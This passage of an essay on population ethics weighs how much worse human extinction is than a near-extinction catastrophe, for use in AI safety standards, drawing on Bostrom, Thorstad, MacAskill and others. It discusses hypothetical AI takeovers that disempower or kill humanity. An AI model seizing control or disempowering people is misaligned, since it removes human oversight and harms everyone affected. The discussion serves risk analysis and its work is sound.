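AI could also take control permanently and leave most people alive. Parfit's comparison doesn't cover this outcome, because the survivors of his war that kills 99% of people remain free. Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (May 2026) described a shift in attention towards outcomes like this one, and especially towards small groups of people using AI to seize extreme power.

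Hutchinson gives several reasons for the shift. Today's AI systems understand human goals better than many people expected ten years ago, which makes an AI with utterly alien goals seem less likely. AI has also progressed quickly enough that governments struggle to adapt, but slowly enough that ambitious people can plan to control it. Dictators, unlike a misaligned AI, usually have some use for other humans.

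The philosopher William MacAskill went further in reply. If AI disempowers humanity, he puts the chance that the species survives past 2100 at more than 50%, and perhaps at 80% or more. He argues that keeping humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so an AI would need only a weak motive to do it, such as nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise made during the takeover. Tristan Katz, another commenter, thinks there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

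MacAskill's argument is strongest if some AI with power cares at least slightly about humans. Keeping people alive would take few resources, but that doesn't help if no AI has any reason to do it, or if humans look like a threat during the takeover itself. His 80% figure and Katz's doubt are each one person's judgement. A commenter called Linch added that a death rate of around 35% seems implausible, and that rates under 5% and over 95% are both more likely. If that's right, an average death toll would be misleading, because a takeover would tend to kill either almost no one or almost everyone.

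MacAskill also argues that AI would settle space in essentially all of these futures, whether or not humans survived. He therefore sees less than a 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. By this measure, an AI that killed every human might not cause extinction in the sense that matters, because it would be humanity's successor. But Greaves required successors to have the same intelligence and sentience as humans, and nobody knows whether an AI that took over would be sentient.

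Hutchinson remains unsure how far to follow the trend, because extinction is permanent, whereas most attempts to shape the distant future fade within years or centuries. Dictators die, and new technology upsets the balance of power. She concedes that advanced AI might weaken both checks, for example by letting a dictator live indefinitely. She also suspects that part of the shift is social, because far more people will join a coalition against concentrated power than one against extinction. MacAskill surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security in February. They ranked concentrated human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth, but he warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

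A standard with a special category for extinction would leave out a takeover in which 8 billion people survived but were disempowered. By MacAskill's estimates, most takeovers would be of this kind. A category for irreversible loss of human control would include them. Someone who cares about extinction because it ends humanity's potential has reason to prefer this wider category, while someone who cares only that human lives continue may not.

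### How extra weight reorders three hazards

The EU code's list of risks covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control. The following comparison assumes that these disasters are equally likely and cost the same to prevent, to isolate the effect of W. The figures for the pandemic and the cyberattack are illustrative.

Suppose the pandemic kills half of humanity, 4.1 billion people, and leaves a 1% chance that the survivors die out. Suppose also that the cyberattack kills 10 million and leaves a 0.1% chance of extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts cyber offence among the catastrophic risks and gives several million deaths as an example of what "catastrophic" means, so 10 million is a severe case. For an AI takeover, if everyone dies in the 20% of cases outside MacAskill's 80% and hardly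 anyone dies otherwise, the expected toll is 1.64 billion.

With no extra weight for extinction, the pandemic ranks first, the takeover second and the cyberattack a distant third. The takeover moves into first place once W passes about 21 billion, or 2.6 times the death toll of extinction. If permanent subjugation forfeits as much of the future as extinction does, and no takeover is reversed, the takeover moves ahead at about 10.7 billion, or 1.3 times the toll. Both multiples are far below the million that Rendall cites. But if the pandemic's survivors had a 20% chance of dying out, no value of W would put the takeover ahead of the pandemic on extinction risk alone. The cyberattack ranks last in every case because it leaves nearly everyone alive and most equipment repairable.

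| Hazard | Likely toll | Chance of recovery | Rank as extra weight for extinction grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Millions to billions; killing everyone would probably take a deliberate effort to reach isolated groups | High, unless survivors number only in the tens of thousands or fewer | Falls behind loss of control, unless survivors have a substantial chance of dying out |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Very uncertain; millions in a severe case | Very high | Stays low, and falls further behind the other two |
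| Loss of control | From almost nobody to everyone, with few cases in between if Linch is right | High if people regain control; close to zero if an AI takes over for good | Rises, and rises sooner if permanent subjugation counts like extinction |

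## Arguments that extinction is far worse than near-extinction

In the comparison of three hazards, an AI takeover ranks above an engineered pandemic once extinction is weighted at 2.6 times its death toll. The philosophers who argue most strongly for preventing extinction give it a far larger weight, usually because they count the future people who would never live if humanity died out.

### The argument from future lives

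The argument has three premises:

1. The future could hold an enormous number of people.
2. Their lives would be good on the whole.
3. An outcome is better if it contains more good lives.

If all three are true, extinction destroys far more value than the deaths alone would, while a recoverable catastrophe leaves most of that value intact.

The claim about numbers is factual. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposed that Earth would stay habitable for another billion years and support a billion people throughout. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Bostrom considers this conservative because it assumes an eighth of today's population and that nobody leaves the planet. Other estimates vary widely. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people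 at a time. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) reports estimates of the expected number of future lives from 10¹³ to 10⁵⁵.

Even on the conservative figure of 10¹⁶ lives, the extra weight for extinction, W, is about 1.2 million times the death toll if each of those lives counts as much as a life today. Programme B, which cuts the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, is then equivalent to averting 2 trillion deaths, compared with 7.38 million for Programme A. Bostrom similarly concludes that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

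Recoverable disasters hardly matter on this way of counting. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom reasons that because galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling them. At that rate, the couple of thousand years that Rodriguez allows for regaining today's technology would be about as bad as a two-in-a-million chance of extinction, and the billions of deaths that caused the delay would add very little.

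The argument assumes that future lives would be good, which is partly a factual claim about whether people will be healthy and free and partly a moral claim about what makes a life worth living. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, because most people already think typical lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation that could settle other stars could presumably provide lives at least as good. Thorstad is more cautious, noting that new technology might spread suffering and oppression on an unimaginable scale. If future lives were only a tenth as good as Bostrom hopes, the argument would give extinction only a tenth of the extra weight. If they were bad on the whole, it would favour extinction.

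The last premise, the total view, is purely moral. As Bostrom describes it, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and a life's value doesn't depend on when someone lives it or whether that person already exists. He thinks the conclusion would hold with some discounting of future lives, but it wouldn't hold with much. At a steady discount of 1% a year, an endless future at today's population would be worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years at that population. Bostrom also accepts that on a person-affecting view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh everything else.

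Several philosophers have drawn practical advice from this. Greaves credits Bostrom, Nick Beckstead and a joint paper with MacAskill for the idea that even a tiny cut in existential risk could have very high expected value. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reports one of Greaves and MacAskill's examples: early work on detecting dangerous asteroids saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each. Ord's *The precipice* focuses on existential risks, while Beckstead defends a broader concern with the far future.

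These writers need further assumptions to get from the three premises to a priority, and Tarsney (2022) sets them out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. The first is that people ought to maximise expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny. The second is that people can change the chance of a good outcome. The third is that the good outcome would last, and that the bad outcome they avoided would have lasted too, since otherwise the difference between them would soon disappear. Extinction is about as lasting as any outcome could be, but survival may not last, because people who get through this century could still go extinct in a later one.

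### How later risks shrink the extra weight

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives assumes that humanity survives for ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to stay below about two in a million per century. Yet many who make the argument think the risk is very high today. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

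In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad explores this tension with a simple model adapted from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value follows an extinction. Humanity gets this century's value if it survives the century, which has probability 1 − r, and the next century's value if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

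V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

Multiplying both sides by (1 − r) gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting the new series from the old one leaves rV = v(1 − r), so

V = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 0.8v/0.2, or 4v. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

If a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The programme therefore gains fr × v/r, or fv.

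If the extinction risk per century (r) is 20% and a programme cuts this century's risk by a tenth (f = 10%), the risk falls to 18%. Surviving this century is worth 5v, where v is the value of one century, so raising the chance of survival by 2 percentage points increases the expected value of the future from 4v to 4.1v. The gain of 0.1v doesn't depend on r, because a higher risk leaves more to cut but also makes the expected future shorter. Even a programme that removed this century's risk entirely would gain only v.

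These figures give a much smaller W. At today's birth rate, 65 billion people would be born in five centuries. Adding the 8.2 billion people who would die makes W about 73 billion, or nine times the death toll. With Bostrom's figure, W was 1.2 million times the death toll.

Weighting extinction at nine times its death toll may not be enough to make it the priority. Programme B's break-even weight of 4.5 left out the births lost during recovery from the 90% disaster, which matter more when the future is short. With W at 73 billion, Programme B is worth 14.6 million deaths averted, about twice as many as Programme A. But Programme A is worth more if over 7 billion or so births would be lost during the recovery, equal to about 56 years of births at today's rate. A recovery taking 240 years would probably exceed that. So someone who accepts the total view and expects a 20% risk of extinction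 in every century could reasonably fund Programme A, which addresses the recoverable disaster.

One objection is that future centuries could be worth much more than this one. Thorstad allows for this with two versions of the model. In one, the value of a century grows linearly, so the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one. In the other, it grows with the square, so the tenth is worth a hundred times as much. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by 10%.

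| | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth in the value of future centuries strengthens the argument a great deal, but mainly for people who already think the risk is low. If every century has the same value v and carries a 20% risk, a programme that cut the risk by a tenth, to 18%, in every future century would gain only five-ninths of v. That cut is far larger than anyone knows how to achieve.

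Risks from other sources reduce the value of work on any single hazard in the same way. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie produced a well-known estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme that would cut biological extinction risk by 1%. One of their three models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad's 2023 paper adds a total extinction risk of 20% per century from all causes, which raises that cost to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the programme lowers only this century's risk, the cost per year of life is $35,000 or more, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. Likewise, preventing an AI catastrophe preserves less of the future if something else is likely to end it soon afterwards.

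### The time of perils

Most people who worry about extinction think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. They don't expect a 20% risk every century forever. Anyone who survives this period may have a very long and safe future.

Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and next, and then drops to 0.1% per century for good. The safe period is worth 999v to anyone who reaches it. Cutting this century's risk by 10% adds 2 percentage points to the chance of surviving the century, and the people it saves then have an 80% chance of surviving the next one. The gain is roughly 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or 16v, which is 160 times as much as with constant risk. Thorstad's results for other cases show how quickly the gain disappears if the dangerous period drags on:

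| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The reply therefore works only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, W is nearly 1,300 times the death toll. For the ratio to reach Bostrom's 1.2 million without a growing population, the later risk has to be about one in a million per century, a drop by a factor of 200,000 within two hundred years.

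One reason to expect such a drop is that humanity might spread to other planets, as the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. Thorstad replies that this would mostly help against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only one in 10,000, and a few settlers on Mars would have little protection against an AI that already controlled the Earth.

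Leopold Aschenbrenner makes an economic argument that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available but objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, whereas most pessimists worry about risks from new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it.

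Another reason, from Bostrom, is that a civilisation with mature technology would have few dangerous inventions left to discover and superintelligent advisers to warn it about the rest. Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. This may be the most important version of the reply for AI safety standards. It is also awkward, because the technology meant to end the danger is a large part of it, and giving a single entity that much power could be the permanent takeover that people fear.

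Thorstad's objections show that nobody should be confident in a safe future, but they don't show that it is impossible, and even a small chance of it can greatly raise the expected loss from extinction. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the million-fold weight, and otherwise expects constant high risk, should still treat extinction as roughly 12,000 times as bad as its death toll. Tarsney finds something similar in his own models. Allowing for uncertainty makes the case for longtermism considerably more robust, but it also exposes that case to the charge of fanaticism, which is letting tiny probabilities of astronomical value decide everything.

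So even people who agree on the total view can disagree about W by a factor of 100,000 or more. Choosing the total view is a moral judgement, but the resulting value of W depends on a forecast of extinction risk over thousands of centuries that nobody can check.

### Reasons that don't depend on the number of future lives

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and before their time. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters regardless of how many people might live in the future. Their positions are among those that Torres (2025) calls "further-loss views" in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*.

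**Debts to the past.** In *The precipice*, Ord argues that people today owe a great deal to the generations who built up their knowledge, institutions and culture. Nobody can repay the dead, so the living may owe it to them to pass this inheritance on. Bostrom suggests a similar duty and doesn't want our generation to be the one that fails in it. He also quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves some loyalty, and thinks even visitors from another planet would owe it respect.

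A debt like this depends on what earlier people did and on whether anyone is left to receive what they handed down, so it doesn't grow when someone discovers that the Earth will stay habitable for an extra billion years. The survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still receive much of what was handed down, so the argument supports giving extinction some extra weight. But neither Ord's appeal nor Bostrom's gives a way to calculate how much, and a weight of a million times the death toll would need some other justification.

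People who care mainly about those now alive could accept the debt if they already believe in obligations to the dead, as many do when they carry out a will. Those who think only the living can be wronged would reject it.

**Projects that need successors.** In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks how people's lives would change if they knew that nobody would come after them. The "afterlife" here is the survival of other people after one's own death. In his first thought experiment, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Scheffler expects that few people would be indifferent to this. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in continuing, because a cure may be decades away and would help patients only briefly even if it came tomorrow. Yet the same researcher works happily today, knowing that the cure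 may come after their own death.

That example combines two losses, because the asteroid ends humanity and also kills everyone the researcher loves. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early, but humanity is about to end. Scheffler finds it plausible that such a world would be full of apathy and despair, and that people might lose some of their pleasure in music, books and food. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

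This is speculation, as Scheffler admits, and he doesn't claim that everyone would react the same way. People might adapt, especially if they had grown up knowing that they were the last generation. Scheffler doubts this and thinks they would lack confidence in their activities from the start. But he needs only the modest claim that many present activities would lose some of their point, which seems very likely for cancer research.

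Someone who cares mainly about people now alive should find this the easiest of the three reasons to accept, because it starts from what those people care about. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* quotes Scheffler's summary that future people "already matter so much to us". The argument also depends on only a few more generations, rather than on a safe future lasting a billion years.

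For the same reason, it supports much less extra weight. Even if the prospect of extinction made the rest of everyone's life worthless, that would be about as bad as killing them all. It would therefore at most double the toll, giving a W of 16.4 billion, and Programme B needs 36.9 billion. If an AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would live through years of despair, and the extra loss would have to be the failure of people's projects after their deaths. Scheffler does think that such failures matter to us. He also claims that successors matter more to us than our own survival, which taken literally could justify a higher W. But he makes that claim only "in certain concrete functional and motivational respects", and it is hard to convert a motive into a number of deaths.

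*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons to sustain humanity. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to that value. Someone can accept the second reason without thinking that every additional happy life makes the world better. Similarly, people who want to save a species from extinction don't usually want as many members of it as possible.

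Frick's reason sharply separates extinction from near-extinction, because humanity would survive a war that killed 99% of people. It also applies to AI, since someone who values humanity as it exists now, as people value an old building or a language, could regard its replacement by artificial minds as a terrible loss, however well those minds lived.

If humanity's survival has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, then extinction is worse than near-extinction by a fixed amount on top of the difference in deaths. The idea of final value doesn't determine how large that amount is. It may be limited because preventing extinction today doesn't make humanity's survival permanent. At a 20% risk of extinction per century, a programme that prevents it now would give humanity about five more centuries on average.

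Someone who cares mainly about present people can agree that humanity is valuable for its own sake, but to choose programme B for that reason, they would have to accept 5.74 million more expected deaths among people now alive in return for a 0.02-percentage-point better chance that humanity continues. That would mean treating humanity's survival as worth another 28.7 billion deaths.

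## Moral views that give little or no extra weight to extinction

Many philosophers would not add 28.7 billion deaths, or any similar number, to the toll of extinction. Émile Torres, who named the further-loss views, calls the main alternative an *equivalence view*. People who hold such a view think extinction is bad only because dying out involves suffering and early deaths. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes going extinct, the process of dying out, from being extinct, the state that follows.

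Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct in a catastrophe would be terrible. People disagree about how good or bad it would be for humans to no longer exist. On an equivalence view, humanity's absence adds nothing to the badness of the catastrophe, while on a further-loss view it is an additional loss and often the largest one. Pro-extinctionists think humanity's absence would be an improvement because it would end human suffering or the harm humans do to other species, though most of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

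When applied to Parfit's two wars, these views differ only about the last 1%:

| View | War that kills 99% | What changes if everyone dies | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 8.1 billion deaths, plus suffering | 82 million more deaths | About 8.2 billion |
| Further-loss | The same | 82 million more deaths, and the loss of whatever later people would have had | Above 8.2 billion, sometimes enormously |
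| Pro-extinctionist | The same | 82 million more deaths, but an end to human suffering or environmental damage | Below 8.2 billion |

The views differ more clearly on an extinction that hurts nobody. If an AI persuaded everyone, by honest argument, to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years, someone with an equivalence view would not object. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, however, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

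People with equivalence views can still worry a great deal about AI. Torres, who mostly holds one, supports strong efforts to prevent extinction because 8.2 billion deaths would be the worst disaster possible. Torres also thinks extinction could cause unusual despair, since people could no longer comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world. That could raise W somewhat, but only if people saw extinction coming, as with Scheffler's argument.

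### The person-affecting view

One argument for an equivalence view starts from the person-affecting view that nothing is worse unless it is worse for somebody. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), Narveson argued that the only morally relevant question about a decision is how it affects people, and that people who don't exist are not a special kind of people. In 1973, Narveson summarized this by saying that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

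Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and thinks most people share it. As evidence, he points out that when economists value road safety, they count the lives a safer road saves but not the children and later descendants of the people saved, who will eventually far outnumber them.

However, few people are neutral about creating miserable lives. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends an asymmetry: there is a strong moral reason not to create a life that would foreseeably not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, explains the usual reasoning, which is that a person created with a terrible life is a victim with a complaint, while declining to create a happy person leaves no victim.

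If that's right, the people who would never live because of extinction are not its victims, however many there would have been, and W stays near 8.2 billion. Frick himself would set W higher, because he thinks humanity's survival has final value.

Jeff McMahan rejects the asymmetry and considers extinction the worst outcome that could practically happen. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) sets out McMahan's case using Jonathan Glover's thought experiment about a pill that makes everyone alive as happy as they could be but leaves them infertile. In Roberts's version, everyone's well-being rises from 8 to 10 and nobody is ever born again. McMahan thinks taking the pill would make things worse. Since it's good for everyone alive, it can only be worse because of the people who would never exist, so they must matter for their own sakes. It also seems arbitrary to count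 a miserable child's interest in not existing but ignore a happy child's interest in existing.

Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter and that existing benefits a happy person. But she thinks a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, so its loss counts against that world. The loss to a happy child who is never born doesn't count, because the child doesn't exist in the world where the loss occurs. Roberts compares this to the ordinary belief that people don't have to have children, but should treat them well if they do.

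This shows that a person-affecting view can give possible people full moral status and still assign no extra weight to extinction. It doesn't show that Roberts's distinction is correct. Many philosophers think the distinction is false, and she argues mainly that McMahan can't assume so. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer finds every defence of the asymmetry unsuccessful and thinks people have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones.

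### The non-identity problem

After a disaster, survivors meet different partners and conceive children at different times, so within a few generations almost nobody alive would have existed without the disaster.

Suppose a disaster ruins farmland for two centuries. Someone born there a hundred years later has a harder life than people would otherwise have had, but without the disaster that person would never have lived. As long as their life is worth living, the disaster wasn't worse for them. On a strict person-affecting view, then, the hardship of later generations doesn't count against the disaster. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. In *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, Karnofsky applies it to climate change, saying that people who want to protect future generations are really hoping for better-off people in place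 of different, worse-off ones.

Thomas describes two responses. The first is to accept the result and hold that ruining the farmland wronged nobody born later, which is a *narrow* view. The second is a *wide* view, which compares the people in one future with an equal number in the other, even if they are different individuals. If the people on the ruined land are worse off than those who would otherwise have lived there, that counts against the disaster. Extra happy people in the larger population still count for nothing, so W stays low.

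The wide view gives up the principle that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for a particular person. That loss seems acceptable, because on the narrow view a company could leave the world in a dreadful state for centuries and be accountable only for the harm to people already alive.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

Broome shares the intuition of neutrality but argues that it leads to contradictions. One contradiction involves three worlds that are the same except for one woman. In world A she never exists, in B she has an excellent life, and in C she has a mediocre life that is still worth living. If adding her is neutral, and "neutral" means equally good, then B and C are each exactly as good as A, so they are equally good. But B is clearly better than C, since she is better off there and nobody is worse off.

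One way out is to say that a neutral change leaves the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. Some choices seem to be like this. Broome mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Neither option was better, but they weren't exactly equal either, because a small improvement to one wouldn't have settled the matter.

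Broome's reply uses a man as well as a woman. The man's lifespans in A and C are Broome's own, and the others fill in his example:

| World | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lives 80 years | Never exists |
| B | Lives 80 years | Lives 40 years |
| C | Lives 60 years | Lives 75 years |

C is better than B, because the woman gains 35 years, the man loses only 20, and the person with the shorter life is better off. B is not worse than A, because the only difference is an added person, which is neutral. Therefore, C is not worse than A. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which would contradict the claim that B is not worse than A.

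But moving from A to C takes 20 years from the man, which is bad, and adds a woman, which is supposed to be neutral. Together, the two changes ought to be bad. Instead, adding the woman cancels out the man's loss. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy".

Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* argues that greedy neutrality has an absurd practical result. Climate change will kill millions of people, but it will also permanently change the size of the population, and greedy neutrality could make the overall result neutral despite those deaths. We would have to conclude that climate change is probably not bad. Extinction would change the size of the future population more than anything else could, so by the same reasoning, killing all 8.2 billion people might be no worse than peace. This is a serious problem for views that try to set future people aside and count only the deaths.

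Roberts responds that adding happy people is neutral only if no other available outcome would be better for those people. This blocks both of Broome's arguments. The mediocre life in the first example isn't a neutral addition, because the woman could have had an excellent one. In the second, her 40 years in B aren't neutral either, because she could have had 75 in C. A drawback is that whether B is worse than A can depend on whether C is also available, which is odd for a ranking of outcomes. The condition also rarely holds in practice, because future people could nearly always have had somewhat better lives, though Roberts says there are ways to relax it.

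Broome's simpler suggestion is that the intuition may be about duty rather than value. A couple might make the world better by having a happy child, yet do nothing wrong by not having one. Broome thinks the same may apply to humanity's effects on population as a whole.

His argument is therefore a much stronger objection to neutrality as a claim about which outcomes are better than as a claim about what people must do. Safety standards mostly concern duties, so a regulator could accept that extinction would be vastly worse than the deaths alone would make it and still deny that companies owe anything to people who will never exist. An official whose job is to choose the policy with the best expected outcome would find that position harder to hold.

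### Contractualism and individual complaints

Under *contractualism*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of duty, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no affected individual could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle because of how it affects them, but not because it lowers the world's total well-being.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

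- it would prevent millions of people from being born
- it would end rational life and civilisation
- it would cause existing people pain or death
- it would involve various psychological traumas

She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. People who are never born can't object to a principle, because they never have to live under it. The loss of civilisation matters, on this view, only through its effects on somebody. If everyone freely chose to let humanity end, and this did no unwanted harm to anyone alive, it wouldn't be wrong.

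In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object that Finneron-Burns and Frick both make the questionable assumption that merely possible people can't be harmed by not existing. Beard and Kaczmarek also argued elsewhere that extinction would violate obligations to past generations, an idea related to Ord's debt to the past. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, Finneron-Burns (2022) replies that their argument relies on an unsupported assumption that existing is an important benefit. Roberts would grant that existing is a benefit but deny that its absence counts against a world without people.

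Contractualists could avoid this dispute by considering only people who will exist anyway. Curran does this in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, assuming that the size of the future population is fixed and that future people have the same sort of complaints as people alive today. Even so, she finds that most attempts to protect the far future do badly by contractualist standards.

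The reason is that contractualists compare complaints one at a time instead of adding them together, so sparing a hundred people a headache can never outweigh saving one person's life. Curran gives an example in which 100 million people each have a 0.005% risk of a fatal disease. Giving them all a cheap pill would remove the risk and save 5,000 lives on average. The same money could instead cure Arthur, who already has the disease and will almost certainly die without treatment. Arthur's complaint about near-certain death is stronger than any one person's complaint about a 0.005% risk, so contractualists would cure Arthur.

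That approach measures complaints *ex ante*, by how a policy changes each person's prospects in advance. Some contractualists prefer to measure them *ex post*, by the harm to the people who will actually suffer it, whoever they turn out to be. If the risks are independent, about 5,000 people will die without the pill, and their complaints are as strong as Arthur's.

This doesn't help with catastrophes, because the risks are not independent. An AI either kills everyone or kills nobody. Curran therefore discounts each complaint according to the small chance that the policy would make the difference. If the disease worked the same way, there would be 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.995%, and Arthur would win again.

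Her argument also has consequences for recoverable disasters. Programme A lowers each living person's chance of dying by 0.09 percentage points, and Programme B lowers it by 0.02. Each person therefore has a stronger complaint if the government rejects A than if it rejects B. But a single patient facing certain death has a stronger complaint than any of them, even though A averts 7.38 million expected deaths. A strict contractualist would give no extra priority to preventing extinction, but might also have to give no priority to preventing catastrophes of any kind.

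Curran recognises the problem. She imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million people, and a man, Donald, who will die without expensive treatment. Governments surely may protect the city rather than treat Donald, but the same reasoning favours treating him.

One of her replies is to judge whole programmes instead of single measures. If each measure has a 1% chance of saving a city, 300 independent measures have about a 95% chance of saving at least one, and the complaints of the people saved are nearly as strong as Donald's. At Programme B's rate of one in 5,000, reaching the same confidence would take about 15,000 measures against separate dangers, which is unrealistic for extinction. Curran admits that this reply has problems. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives still seems worthwhile, even though the people it might save have weaker complaints than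 Donald's. A useless measure could also be approved by being added to a programme that already works.

Her other reply is about why the chance of saving anyone is low. Earthquake-resistant buildings work, and the only doubt is when an earthquake will come, so over a long enough period they will almost certainly save lives. Curran thinks the chance is low for the far future because we lack control over it, and that waiting longer doesn't make success more likely.

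She counts unaligned AI among the risks of this second type, but whether it belongs there depends on the safety measure. If the chance of AI killing everyone now alive were 10%, and a safety rule reliably halved it, each person's risk would fall by 5 percentage points, 250 times as much as under Programme B. Someone facing certain death would still have a stronger complaint, but this one would be much stronger than those Curran finds for most work on the far future, and living people could make it on their own behalf.

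### When a recoverable catastrophe ranks as worse

If extinction has little or no extra weight, a disaster with survivors can be worse than extinction, because the survivors and their descendants may suffer for a long time. When a disaster kills 99% of people, the deaths of the remaining 1% would add little to the toll, so a little suffering among the survivors is enough to make their survival the worse outcome.

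Suppose that the 99% war kills 8.118 billion people and that the hardship each of the 82 million survivors suffers is half as bad as dying. That hardship adds the equivalent of 41 million deaths. Suppose also that 10 billion people are born during the recovery, and 1% of them have lives so miserable that it would have been better never to live. If each of those 100 million lives is as bad as a death, the war's total harm is equivalent to 8.259 billion deaths. Extinction's is 8.2 billion, so the recoverable war is worse. The two would be equally bad if 0.41% of the people born during the recovery had such lives.

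This result depends on counting miserable lives while ignoring the other 9.9 billion. Counting this way can also make extinction preferable to peace, because some people will be miserable even in peacetime. If 1% of future lives are that bad, the miserable lives would outweigh the deaths of everyone alive today after 820 billion births, which would take about 6,300 years at the current birth rate. Anyone who expected humanity to last longer than that would have to prefer extinction. Karnofsky raises a similar objection by imagining a 99% chance of an enormous, flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally enormous dystopia. If good lives are neutral and bad ones are bad, we should hope that neither comes about.

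Thomas thinks a defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion. He uses the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The prospect of good lives may not require anyone to create them, but it can justify creating a population in which some lives go badly. In the worked case, the 9.9 billion good lives can then offset the 100 million miserable ones, but no more than that. The war's total falls to 8.159 billion, and extinction is again worse than the war, by the equivalent of 41 million deaths.

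He leaves open whether good future lives can also justify making people now alive worse off. On what he calls a *hard* view, they can't, so choosing Programme B over Programme A for the sake of future people would be wrong. On a *soft* view, that choice would be permissible but not required, so a company could choose to give extinction extra weight.

The wide view brings back the surprising result that the war is worse than extinction. Suppose that the 10 billion people born during the recovery are worse off than the people who would have lived in peacetime, and that the average loss is a tenth as bad as a death. Compared with peace, the war then does harm equal to another billion deaths, for a total of 9.159 billion. Extinction leaves no later people to be worse off, so its total stays at 8.2 billion.

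| Who counts | 99% war, in billions of deaths | Extinction | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 8.159 | 8.2 | Extinction, slightly |
| Also miserable future lives, with no offset | 8.259 | 8.2 | The war, slightly |
| Also miserable future lives, which good ones can offset | 8.159 | 8.2 | Extinction, slightly |
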